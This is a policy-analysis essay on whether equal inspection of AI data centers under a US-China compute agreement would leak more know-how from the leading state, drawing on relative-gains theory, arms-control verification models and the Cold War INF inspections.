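# Does equal inspection expose the leading AI power more than its rivals?

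## The objection and the inspections it concerns

Verification is how each side of an arms control agreement checks that the other is keeping it. It is symmetric when each side accepts the same checks it imposes, which looks fair between states of equal strength. The objection in the case of artificial intelligence (AI) is that if one state is ahead, identical inspections expose more valuable knowledge on its side, and the state behind may use what it learns to catch up.

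Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model above a fixed size without notifying the other. To check, each sends inspectors to the other's largest AI data centers, which are warehouse-sized buildings full of computers where companies train their models and run them for customers. Both teams follow the same rules on the number of visits a year, the days of notice, the rooms they can enter, and their right to ask for documents. This is equal inspection, and it would still be equal if a common inspectorate visited both countries. American developers are ahead, by months on most estimates, so the United States is the leader in this example and China is the follower. The argument is the same for any other leader and follower, or if China were ahead of the United States.

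### What the inspectors would see

The most conspicuous things in the building are the racks of specialized chips, with their power and cooling equipment. The chips supply compute, the operations used to train and run a model. An inspector would want to count them because their number helps determine the upper limit on what the site can have trained. That limit, measured in operations, is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. A hundred thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40 percent of that speed for ninety days, perform about 3 × 10^26 operations.

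Counting chips reveals little about method. Seeing a rack of processors does not teach a visitor how to make them, let alone how to train a good model on them. The 40 percent figure is more sensitive, because keeping so many chips busy takes skill, and a developer may not want a rival to know how well it does this.

In this debate, know-how means the knowledge needed to build the most advanced models: training methods, data recipes, model designs and engineering practice. An inspector could learn more of it from the wiring between the chips than from the chips themselves. Developers split a large model and its training across thousands of processors, which must constantly exchange results, and an expert can get some idea of how they split the work from the pattern of cables and switches.

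Training records can reveal even more of a developer's know-how. A log of a training run shows how many chips were used and for how long, which is what the inspector needs to know. The same log may also show what data the developer used and in what proportions, which settings it chose, and which experiments failed. Knowing about the failures is valuable to a rival, who can avoid repeating them. The code that runs the training also contains the developer's know-how.

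Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are a product and don't show how the developer made them. But anyone who copies them has the model, so for most developers they would be the worst single loss. Some of the most valuable know-how is in engineers' heads, and inspectors would learn it only if the rules let them interview staff.

The inspectors in this case need to know only whether any run exceeded the threshold without notice. Anything else they learn is collateral information. But the same file often contains both the evidence and the secrets. Access that proves compliance can therefore also expose what a rival could exploit, a problem arms control scholars call the transparency-security trade-off.

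Several methods can ease the trade-off. Under managed access, the two sides agree beforehand to limit what a visit reveals, by covering equipment, fixing routes, or using instruments that show only a yes or a no. Other designs replace much of the visit with evidence that a computer can test, which the prover (the party that must show it kept the rule) gives to the verifier (the party that checks). This evidence could be an attestation, which is a signed technical statement, made by hardware or software, about what a machine ran. It could also be a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a record so that its owner cannot change it later, without revealing the record. A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With or without an agreement, each state can also watch the other through its national technical means,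 which are its own satellites, sensors and intelligence.

### The argument in numbered form

Critics of equal inspection seldom spell out every step. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Both states grant each other the same access on the same terms.
2. The leader has more know-how to expose than the follower has.
3. Inspectors pick up some of that know-how in the course of their work.
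4. The follower can put to use what its inspectors pick up.
5. The leader cares about its position relative to the follower, as well as about what it gains in itself.
6. Therefore equal rules cost the leader more than they cost the follower.

Premise 1 describes the treaty. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are factual claims that evidence can support or weaken. Premise 5 is about the leader's aims, so measuring anyone's technology won't settle it.

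Premise 2 is not quite a truism, because a state can be ahead overall and behind in some areas. Developers who are short of chips, for instance, have had every reason to learn to use them efficiently. Each side's exposure depends on the know-how it has and the other lacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers have mastered 100 important techniques and Chinese developers 80, and that 75 of these are common to both. Chinese inspectors then have 25 new techniques to find, and American inspectors have 5. If each team, under identical rules, learns a fifth of what is new to it, the Chinese team learns five techniques and the American team learns one.

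If each team picks up one hundredth instead of a fifth, the ratio is still five to one, but the Chinese team can expect to learn only a quarter of a technique and the American team a twentieth. The difference no longer matters very much. A critic therefore has to show both that the leader would leak more than the follower and that the leak would be large. Premise 3 then depends mostly on how the two sides design the inspection.

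Premise 4 is also a matter of degree. A technique that needs more chips than the follower owns is worth little to it for now, and so is a technique that the follower's own researchers would have found a month later.

The objection depends on premise 5 more than it seems to, because know-how, unlike territory, stays with the leader even after a rival gets it. The leader is harmed only by what the follower can now do, such as sell competing models or build better cyberweapons. A government that judged the treaty by relative gains, meaning what it gets compared with what its rival gets, would count all of the follower's progress as a loss, while one that cared only about its own safety and prosperity would count just the progress that threatened them, which might be a lot or a little.

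Even if all five premises hold, they show only that the leader loses more than its rival under equal rules. To conclude that the leader should refuse the agreement, the critic needs a further premise, that the leader's extra loss exceeds whatever it gains from holding its rival to the agreement.

### Dodge and Hochberg's case against AI arms control

The strongest current statement of the critics' case is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an essay that the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published in July. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar there, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They object to any AI agreement with China, not just to inspections. They consider it a category error to count and cap AI like missiles, because AI is a general-purpose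 technology and not a class of weapons.

The part of their case nearest to the leakage objection is historical. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed, in his "Atoms for Peace" address to the United Nations, that states pool nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use under what became the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some of the technology and trained personnel, Dodge and Hochberg write, ended up in weapon programs. They conclude that frameworks of this type do not restrain a technology with both civil and military uses when states are determined to weaponize it; they spread it. They see the same danger in the World AI Cooperation Organization that China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. Such a body would suit a fast follower, they argue, by "imposing technological diffusion and regulatory delay on the leader". (Both passages stand in a section that, according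 to a note at the end of the essay, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote, with the two authors editing.)

Atoms for Peace is weaker evidence about inspection than it looks. Eisenhower proposed to share nuclear materials and expertise, so the program was meant to spread know-how, and the problem was that some recipients misused it. Inspectors who count chips are not there to teach. The precedent applies directly to proposals to share AI technology, which Li's plan includes, but it applies to data center inspections only by analogy.

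They also write that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons in question, while an unscrupulous adversary willing to violate them "learned more about the allegedly regulated systems". This seems to be a point about research, though out of context it could be read as a claim that inspectors bring home secrets. A state that obeys a ban stops experimenting with the banned system, while a state that violates it continues and gains the experience. The dishonest party therefore has the advantage, whether or not it is ahead.

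Much of the essay's force comes from two claims that do not depend on leaks. First, Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat. They argue that American companies will more or less obey a treaty because US law backs it, while the Chinese Communist Party will make sure that Chinese companies do not. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear agreements. Second, they hold that limits slow the leader. China is behind in AI models and in the hardware to run them, they argue, and would gain on net from a rule that holds everyone else back while it tries to speed up.

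The claim about slowing is an objection to the rule, not to inspections. It would hold even if inspectors saw nothing, because a cap on the size of training runs first constrains whoever is closest to it.

The claim about cheating and the leakage objection call for opposite remedies. If China is likely to cheat, the natural response is to let inspectors see more rooms and more records at shorter notice, but the risk that inspectors will carry off know-how is a reason to limit that access. A critic can consistently hold both views, but simply tightening or loosening the rules won't address both concerns.

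Dodge and Hochberg avoid the difficulty by giving up on verification, which they call almost impossible against an adversary regime. They point out that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". That is a good argument against trying to verify what a model is used for. It is weaker against a rule on training compute, which inspectors could check against chips and power supply, although Dodge and Hochberg assert that computing time is not amenable to inspection either. They want Washington to rely on unilateral denial through strict export controls on chips, chipmaking tools, software and cloud access, while American industry goes as fast as it can.

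### Where US-Chinese diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed to any inspection of AI facilities, and none of the AI outcomes they have announced this year provides for one. They do have a dialogue and an arrangement for warning each other.

The dialogue goes back to May, when President Trump visited Beijing and he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, days before Xi's return visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a plan to Chinese officials for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the two sides kept chip export controls out of it.

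The summit then produced the formal commitment. In the Chinese text, given in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides establish an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House text, which appears in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same but uses "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term, in place of AI. The commitment is thin. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither side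 had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Expectations for November were a little higher. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as Reuters reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest thing to access currently proposed, but it falls far short of inspection. Each government chooses what to show, so a leader worried about its know-how can leave out the sensitive parts.

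Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both favored at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not defined the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduced the official Chinese account, in which Xi asked for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. That account lists no new AI agreement and contains nothing about whether the technical talks due before the summit took place.

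The most definite result came a day later, when Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives no detail on how either side would check this, and it is hard to see how a visit to a data center could verify it. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

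American policy on chips has meanwhile moved in the direction that Dodge and Hochberg want. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Congress is considering further measures. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists several in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, including a Chip Security Act that would make businesses track their chips to prevent smuggling. This tracking would be a kind of one-sided monitoring, and it would not expose anything in an American laboratory to a Chinese visitor.

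The administration's statements leave little doubt about premise 5, at least. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent announced the understanding on military AI and, in the same interview, called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

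## What theories of rivalry say about unequal gains

When Bessent called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, he was thinking in relative gains, meaning how much one country gains compared with the other. By that standard, a treaty that makes both countries safer can still be bad for the United States if it helps China more. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1970s over whether, and under what conditions, states judge deals this way. The answer affects how large a leak from inspections the leading power could tolerate before giving up on a treaty.

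### A formula for minding the gap

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the classic statement of the relative-gains view in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz was a realist, who explained world politics by the absence of any authority above states. Each state has to look after its own safety, and a partner today may later become an enemy. A state considering a deal therefore asks which side will gain more, since that side could use the difference to damage or destroy the other.

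Joseph Grieco put the idea into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), an essay against scholars who thought that international institutions could largely overcome the problem. A state will turn down a deal that would bring it large gains, he argued, if it expects its partners to gain more. In simplified notation, the value of a deal to a state is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how sensitive the state is to a gap between them. With k at zero, only the state's own payoff counts. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies, according to Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, and between the United States and China it is presumably well above.

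To apply the formula to inspections, with invented numbers, suppose that mutual restraint in AI is worth 10 to each side, but that inspectors carry know-how from the leader to the follower, which lowers the leader's gain by 2 and raises the follower's by 6. The leader ends up with 8 and the follower with 16, so the leader's utility is 8 − 8k. It refuses the deal if k is greater than 1, even though it would gain 8 in absolute terms. The follower's utility is 16 + 8k, so it likes the deal more if it cares more about the gap, which makes its enthusiasm for equal inspection poor evidence of good faith.

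Now suppose the two sides design the inspection better, so that the leak lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.3 and raises the follower's by 1. The payoffs are then 9.7 and 11, the leader's utility is 9.7 − 1.3k, and it accepts the deal up to a k of about 7.5. The leader's aims are the same as before, but the leak is about a sixth of its earlier size. As a result, a leader that puts more than seven times as much weight on the gap in payoffs will now sign.

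Lieshout noticed that Grieco's formula allows some deals that his prose rules out. Grieco wrote that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more. But under the formula, a state with a k of 0.7 accepts a deal that gives it 25 and its partner 60, because 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive. A state with a moderate concern for relative gains can therefore accept quite lopsided deals.

The follower could also even out the gains by compensating the leader, an option the formula leaves out. In the large-leak example, the two sides gain 24 between them. If the follower gave the leader something else worth 4, such as a trade concession or a lower limit on its own computing, each would gain 12 and the leader's k would no longer matter. But both governments would have to agree on what the leak was worth, and neither could know this until the inspectors had left.

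### The alternative to a deal

Lieshout's more serious criticism is that Grieco measured gains from the wrong baseline. A state compares a deal with the situation it would face without one, so it will join an alliance that benefits its ally far more than itself if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

The correction matters a lot in the AI case, because hardly anyone expects the situation to stay the same without an agreement. The table uses the same two deals as the example and changes only what would happen without a deal. The numbers are again invented.

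| Without a deal | Payoffs (leader, follower) | Leader accepts the large leak if k is below | Leader accepts the small leak if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0, 0 | 1 | 7.5 |
| The race hurts both equally | −4, −4 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| The follower catches up anyway | 0, 4 | 2 | no limit |
| The lead keeps growing | 3, −3 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

In the third row, the follower will close part of the gap even without a deal, so the leader loses little to a small leak that it would otherwise have kept, and it should accept however jealous it is. In the last row, the leader would give up a growing advantage by accepting. Its utility without the deal is 3 + 6k, so even a perfect inspection that leaked nothing and gave each side 10 would be acceptable only up to a k of about 1.2.

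A leader that expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly therefore has little reason to join, and better inspection technology will do little to change that. This applies only if the leader is confident in that expectation. A leader that sees an even chance of being overtaken within a few years falls between the last two rows, and one that fears its own models as well as its rival's would have to lower the 3.

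The same calculation applies to the follower. If it expects to catch up, its utility without a deal is 4 + 4k, using its own k, and it accepts a leak-free deal only if that k is below 1.5. Sealing the leak therefore makes the deal easier for the leader to accept and harder for the follower. Diplomacy is hardest when the leader is sure it will pull away and the follower is sure it will catch up, because each then expects its position to improve with time.

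### When a rival's gain is dangerous

Robert Powell, an American game theorist, thought it was a mistake to treat k as a fixed trait of a government, as this section has so far. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, built a simple model in which the concern for relative gains depends on the constraints that states face. A state in the model wants only to do well for itself, but if its rival can use a larger gain to attack it successfully, it will behave as if it minded the gap between their gains. If an attacker would lose more than it gained by using force, the state can ignore the gap.

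Political scientist Steven Miller put Powell's point more bluntly in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). He wrote that people who argue over whether states pursue absolute or relative gains are arguing about what to assume, and no evidence can settle that. Conditions in a state's security environment, such as whether attackers have the advantage over defenders, determine how much it worries about relative gains.

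For AI, this means k should be low for know-how that only helps the follower sell competing models, and higher for know-how that helps it build cyberweapons. But the same training technique may do both. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so a modest gain in AI would not let either conquer the other without heavy losses. Powell's argument supports a high k only if AI could weaken nuclear deterrence or give its owner some other way to coerce a nuclear power.

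Some people believe it could, and that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI will be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Miller's remark about repeated games applies here. Two players who meet repeatedly can benefit from cooperating, because each can punish the other's cheating next time, but if one of them can eliminate the other, there may not be a next time. Someone who expects AI to be decisive in this way will set k very high, which is consistent with that expectation. The disagreement is then about what AI will be able to do, and theories of how states behave won't resolve it.

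Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but showed that they matter much less as more states compete. With five roughly equal powers, a state that loses a little ground to one partner may gain on the other three, and a state that stays out of every deal falls behind all those that cooperate. This gives little reassurance about AI, where competition is close to the two-player contest in which the problem is worst. The result would become more relevant if developers in several other countries reached the frontier.

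Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by cheating whatever the other does. Whether AI restraint is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the rule. Each side may well prefer to break a cap on the size of training runs while the other keeps it. But a government would have reason to comply with a rule against releasing a model that its own developer cannot control, even if its rival did not.

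In a later exchange with Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons a government might be sensitive to gaps. He may have been right about Powell. A government can dislike being overtaken because it values prestige, or because it cannot foresee what a rival will do with its gains, and American officials give both reasons when they talk about AI.

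### Coe and Vaynman's two requirements

The argument over relative gains assumes that inspection reveals more than whether a state is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) made this leak part of the theory. Arming is enormously expensive (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016), and rivals could often reach the same balance of power for less by agreeing to limits. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a state can dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect. The paper argues that states often refuse because the rival would see other things as well.

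Their basic model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it, bargaining over something they both want. In each round the monitor either takes costly action, which can mean an attack or an arms buildup of its own, or offers the other state a share. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can secretly invest in arms. The investment has a cost, c, and succeeds with probability λ. (Coe and Vaynman write k for the cost, which has nothing to do with Grieco's k.)

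Both states know all the costs, payoffs and probabilities. Both can see whether the arming state has let inspectors in, and both learn immediately if an investment succeeds. The monitor is uncertain only about whether a secret investment is under way. If there is one, the monitor detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the arming state is open to inspection. There are no false alarms.

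A deal without inspections, which relies on the monitor's own satellites and spies, is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

S is the surplus, what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what the arming state would gain from new arms, compared with what it would get if the monitor caught and punished it. The factor δ, slightly less than 1, discounts the future. The left side is the most the arming state can lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that the monitor finds out, either by detecting the investment or because the new arms appear. The right side is the expected benefit of cheating, minus its cost.

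With illustrative values of 15 for S, 30 for G, 0.3 for λ and 1 for c, and no discounting, the condition becomes 15(0.3 + 0.7τ) ≥ 8, so the monitor has to catch a secret investment at least one time in three. If new arms would be worth 40 instead of 30, it has to catch nearly two in three. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises with the temptation to cheat and with the cheater's technical skill, since a skilled state is likely to succeed before anyone notices.

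If satellites and spies can't reach the minimum, the arming state has to let inspectors in, and the security requirement then applies. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. The more they see, the better the monitor would do in a conflict, and at some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. The arming state can foresee this, so it will not allow access beyond that point.

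A deal with inspections therefore needs a level of access that is above the floor set by transparency and below the ceiling set by security. To continue the example, suppose that the monitor catches 10 percent of secret investments by its own means, that the floor is one in three, and that the arming state is safe as long as inspections improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict by no more than 7 units. If each additional ten percentage points of detection adds 2 units, the ceiling is 45 percent, and the two sides can settle anywhere between 33 and 45. If each ten points adds 4 units, the ceiling falls to 27.5 percent, which is below the floor. No amount of inspection will then do, because whatever would satisfy one side is unsafe for the other. (In the full model the floor can move too, because the monitor's gain from access also changes the punishments available.)

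Coe and Vaynman showed that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would always be a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. That is a strong reason to work on inspections that reveal less. But the result depends on their model's assumptions, including that limits are worth having for both sides and that each side correctly understands the other's payoffs.

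Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, on the great powers between the world wars, and on the Cold War. They expect the trade-off to be worst when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to something civilian, because inspectors then need to look at more places more closely. They also expect it to be worse when other secrets are kept near what the inspectors came to see. By these standards, the trade-off does not look too severe for the leading American data centers. They are large, and most belong to private companies in a country with a free press, conditions close to those in Coe and Vaynman's example of a state that can safely accept inspection. But that example is about military secrets, and the secrets kept near the evidence in a data center are mostly commercial.

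In an appendix to the article, Coe and Vaynman extended the model so that both states can arm and both can monitor. If the trade-off is too severe for either side, there is no deal. The outcome in this version depends on whether each side can bear its own exposure, rather than on whether the leader would lose more than the follower, as critics of equal inspection stress. A treaty could fail because the follower could not bear its exposure. The model also has a separate level of access for each state, and the two levels need not be equal. Two governments that found identical inspections unworkable could still look for unequal ones that worked, although the leader's own temptation to cheat would limit how far it could restrict inspectors' access.

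In this version, the leader's exposure also weakens its bargaining position, because it improves the follower's prospects in a conflict. The follower then has less to fear from a breakdown in talks and can hold out for better terms.

Coe and Vaynman suggested that a third party could ease the trade-off by inspecting both states and reporting only whether each had complied. Both states would have to trust it to report honestly and to keep spies out of its staff. AI adds a further difficulty, because anyone who can judge a training log can also learn from it.

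### Technologies that resist inspection

For some technologies, inspectors need extensive access to verify compliance, but states can safely allow only limited access. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts weapons technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely both the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Monitors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and that access reveals more about other activities when the technology is widely integrated.

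Vaynman and Volpe applied the scheme to 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But it is a niche technology, so states could accept intrusive inspections without revealing much about the rest of their forces. Shipbuilding is widespread, but battleships are easy to recognize, so rivals could check limits from outside. Some technologies, including drones, cyber weapons and modern space systems, are both hard to distinguish from civilian versions and widely integrated. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a dead zone, where almost no agreement has succeeded.

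They put AI in the dead zone too, and predict that arms control will fail there even after uncertainty about the technology fades. The signs of military use would be hidden in code, and states would not reveal their algorithms to a rival for fear of exposing other forces or commercial products. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

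This is a serious challenge to any AI treaty, but it is a forecast, because AI was not one of the 24 technologies. Their rules for selecting cases excluded technologies that are only components of weapons or that merely improve weapons. The forecast is also about limits on military AI. Like Dodge and Hochberg's point about a model's uses, it has less force against a cap on the size of training runs, which would apply to chatbots and targeting systems alike. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility in a footnote about the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Inspectors would not have had to distinguish truck factories from tank factories, but the powers would have lost the use of trucks.

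A cap on the largest training runs would sacrifice some civilian benefits, but far fewer than a ban on trucks would. It would move AI out of the dead zone and nearer to warships, where the inspectors' task is manageable and the main problem is what else they see. Vaynman and Volpe found that in such cases states relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections by place and time. The cap works only as long as computing is a good proxy for danger. If developers learned to build dangerous models with small runs, inspectors would have to go back to reading code.

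### From exposed weakness to copied know-how

Coe and Vaynman's model mainly concerns exposed vulnerabilities, such as a radar's location or a regime's weak point, whereas the objection to equal AI inspections is that the follower could take know-how home and use it. Vaynman and Volpe do include industrial espionage among the risks, and they note that a rival can turn commercial secrets into economic and eventually military power, but they do not model this. Replacing vulnerability with know-how changes the theory in several ways.

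In Coe and Vaynman's model, what the monitor learns about a base hurts the arming state only if the agreement breaks down. AI know-how gained through inspection, by contrast, is useful every day, including to a follower that keeps the agreement. So even a treaty that nobody breaks does the leader some harm for as long as it lasts. Grieco's formula, with its payoffs of 8 and 16, describes this better than a model in which the harm comes only from betrayal.

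The leader also cannot take know-how back. In the model, a state regains its old position once it stops admitting inspectors. That is roughly right for a vulnerability, because the state can move a missile or change a code, but the follower keeps a training method after inspections end. Know-how also accumulates, so a leak that looks tolerable on one visit may not be after ten years of visits. The security requirement therefore has to limit the total leak over the life of the treaty. However, some know-how goes out of date, and in a fast-moving field a method may be obsolete before it has helped the follower much.

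Know-how leaked through inspection also makes cheating easier. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it raises λ, the chance that a secret program succeeds, which raises the minimum level of monitoring the follower requires.

The change in who is exposed favors the critics most. In Coe and Vaynman's original model, inspections expose a state's vulnerabilities, which have no particular connection with being ahead. A weaker state may have more to hide, because inspectors would discover how weak it is or find the few sites that an enemy needs to destroy. In that model, then, there is no reason to expect equal inspections to favor the follower. That expectation arises only when inspections leak know-how. Inspections of AI facilities would expose both know-how and vulnerabilities, since a map of a data center's power and cooling systems would help a saboteur from either country. A full account would therefore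 have to add the follower's loss of safety to the leader's loss of know-how, which the critics already count.

### Models of technology races

A leak may also change how carefully both sides work. In *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, where e is the enmity between the teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

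Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It prefers to undercut if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't be any safer than that without losing. With an enmity e of 0.5 and a lead Δ of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6. If a leak cuts the lead to 0.2, its safety falls to 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises from 40 to 60 percent. On this account, a leak harms the follower as well as the leader, because a disaster would hurt both.

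Inspection can raise the danger in the model even if no know-how passes between teams, because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that risk tends to grow as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is barely ahead has a reason to cut corners. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later qualified this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where revealing capabilities can make the race safer by discouraging a competitor that turns out to be far behind, but can also spur on two that turn out to be close. By that reasoning, inspections that disclosed capabilities would be more dangerous if the leader were a few months ahead than if it were several years ahead.

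Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager reached a more hopeful conclusion about know-how in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. They studied bargains in which a leader deliberately shares knowledge with a laggard that agrees in return to stop racing, much as the nuclear powers offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The laggard could take the knowledge and keep racing from a better position, but if it keeps its promise, the transfer improves safety.

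Inspectors' leaks fall somewhere between theft and such a bargain. The leader does not choose what leaks, but it gets the follower's restraint in exchange for admitting the inspectors, so it could count the expected leak as a concession and ask for more in return. Another assumption in the models of corner-cutting is that each team sets its own level of safety. If a treaty set a minimum level and inspectors could enforce it, a narrower lead would no longer force the leader below it. A cap on computing alone would not have this effect, because a developer can be careless with a small model too.

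## Which side past inspection regimes exposed

In 1951 the CIA studied whether the United States or the Soviet Union would learn more from inspecting the other's armed forces. The plan was a phased count of all troops and weapons on both sides, including atomic weapons. The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* assumed that the Soviets would act in bad faith, but still concluded that the United States would probably gain more at first. The Soviets already knew a great deal about America, while Americans knew little about the Soviet Union, so Washington would learn more than Moscow from a simple count.

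The advantage would shift as inspectors examined more sensitive things. The analysts therefore wanted to exclude research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons, because these showed the extent of American technological superiority. Inspectors would check numbers, types and sizes, but not performance.

This 75-year-old argument is close to the objection to equal AI inspections. But the CIA was weighing both how much each side had worth hiding and how much of it the other side already knew. The United States had more advanced technology that inspections could expose, though it also stood to learn more from them because it was the more open country.

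### The American retreat on missile inspections

Both considerations came up again in the talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the two superpowers gave up their land-based missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States led in military technology and had long been the side that demanded inspections. Many of the missiles sat on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not count them reliably. From the early 1980s American negotiators asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviets refused.

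In March 1987 the Reagan administration proposed a detailed inspection plan. It would have placed 200 Soviet inspectors at between six and fourteen American missile facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987), and let each side visit other suspect sites without the host's consent. By then Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted inspections in principle. Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle was not worried because, like the CIA in 1951, he thought the more open country had more to learn. He also pointed out that the inspectors would not be given blueprints.

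Officials called the original plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets demand a tour of a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy demanded a ban on short-notice inspections wherever Soviet visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*. Britain and West Germany did not want inspectors near their own bases. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States also worried about exposing stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and that the CIA even recommended doing without on-site inspections.

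In August Reagan gave up most of the plan. The Soviets had by then started asking for more access than the Americans wanted to give. According to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz deeper verification in April than the United States was ready to accept. The chief Soviet negotiator complained that American inspectors would stop at the factory gates, even though his side was proposing to let them in.

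The episode supports the critics of equal inspection up to a point. Once reciprocal access became a real possibility, the more advanced state decided that its own proposal would reveal too much. But the motives were mixed. Some hard-liners had backed strict inspections to make the Soviets reject the treaty, Time magazine reported, and the agencies objected because they feared the Soviets might agree. Officials also had another legitimate reason to want less access. In July Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, whereas the earlier plan had let each side keep 100 warheads. A total ban would also eliminate the plants and depots that served the missiles, which would make a hidden force harder to maintain, and inspectors would no longer have to tell legal missiles of this type from illegal ones.

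A stricter rule, in other words, can need less inspection. (It can also raise the stakes, since a few hidden missiles matter more when the other side has none.)

One factory, at Votkinsk in Russia, remained a problem. It assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed but that had the same first stage as the banned SS-20. If inspectors opened every canister that left the plant, they would learn a lot about a permitted missile. American engineers developed a scanner that used a type of X-ray to measure the second stage, where the two missiles differed, without opening the canister. The Soviets worried about the device for years, and later accused the Americans of taking images a few centimeters larger than the agreement allowed.

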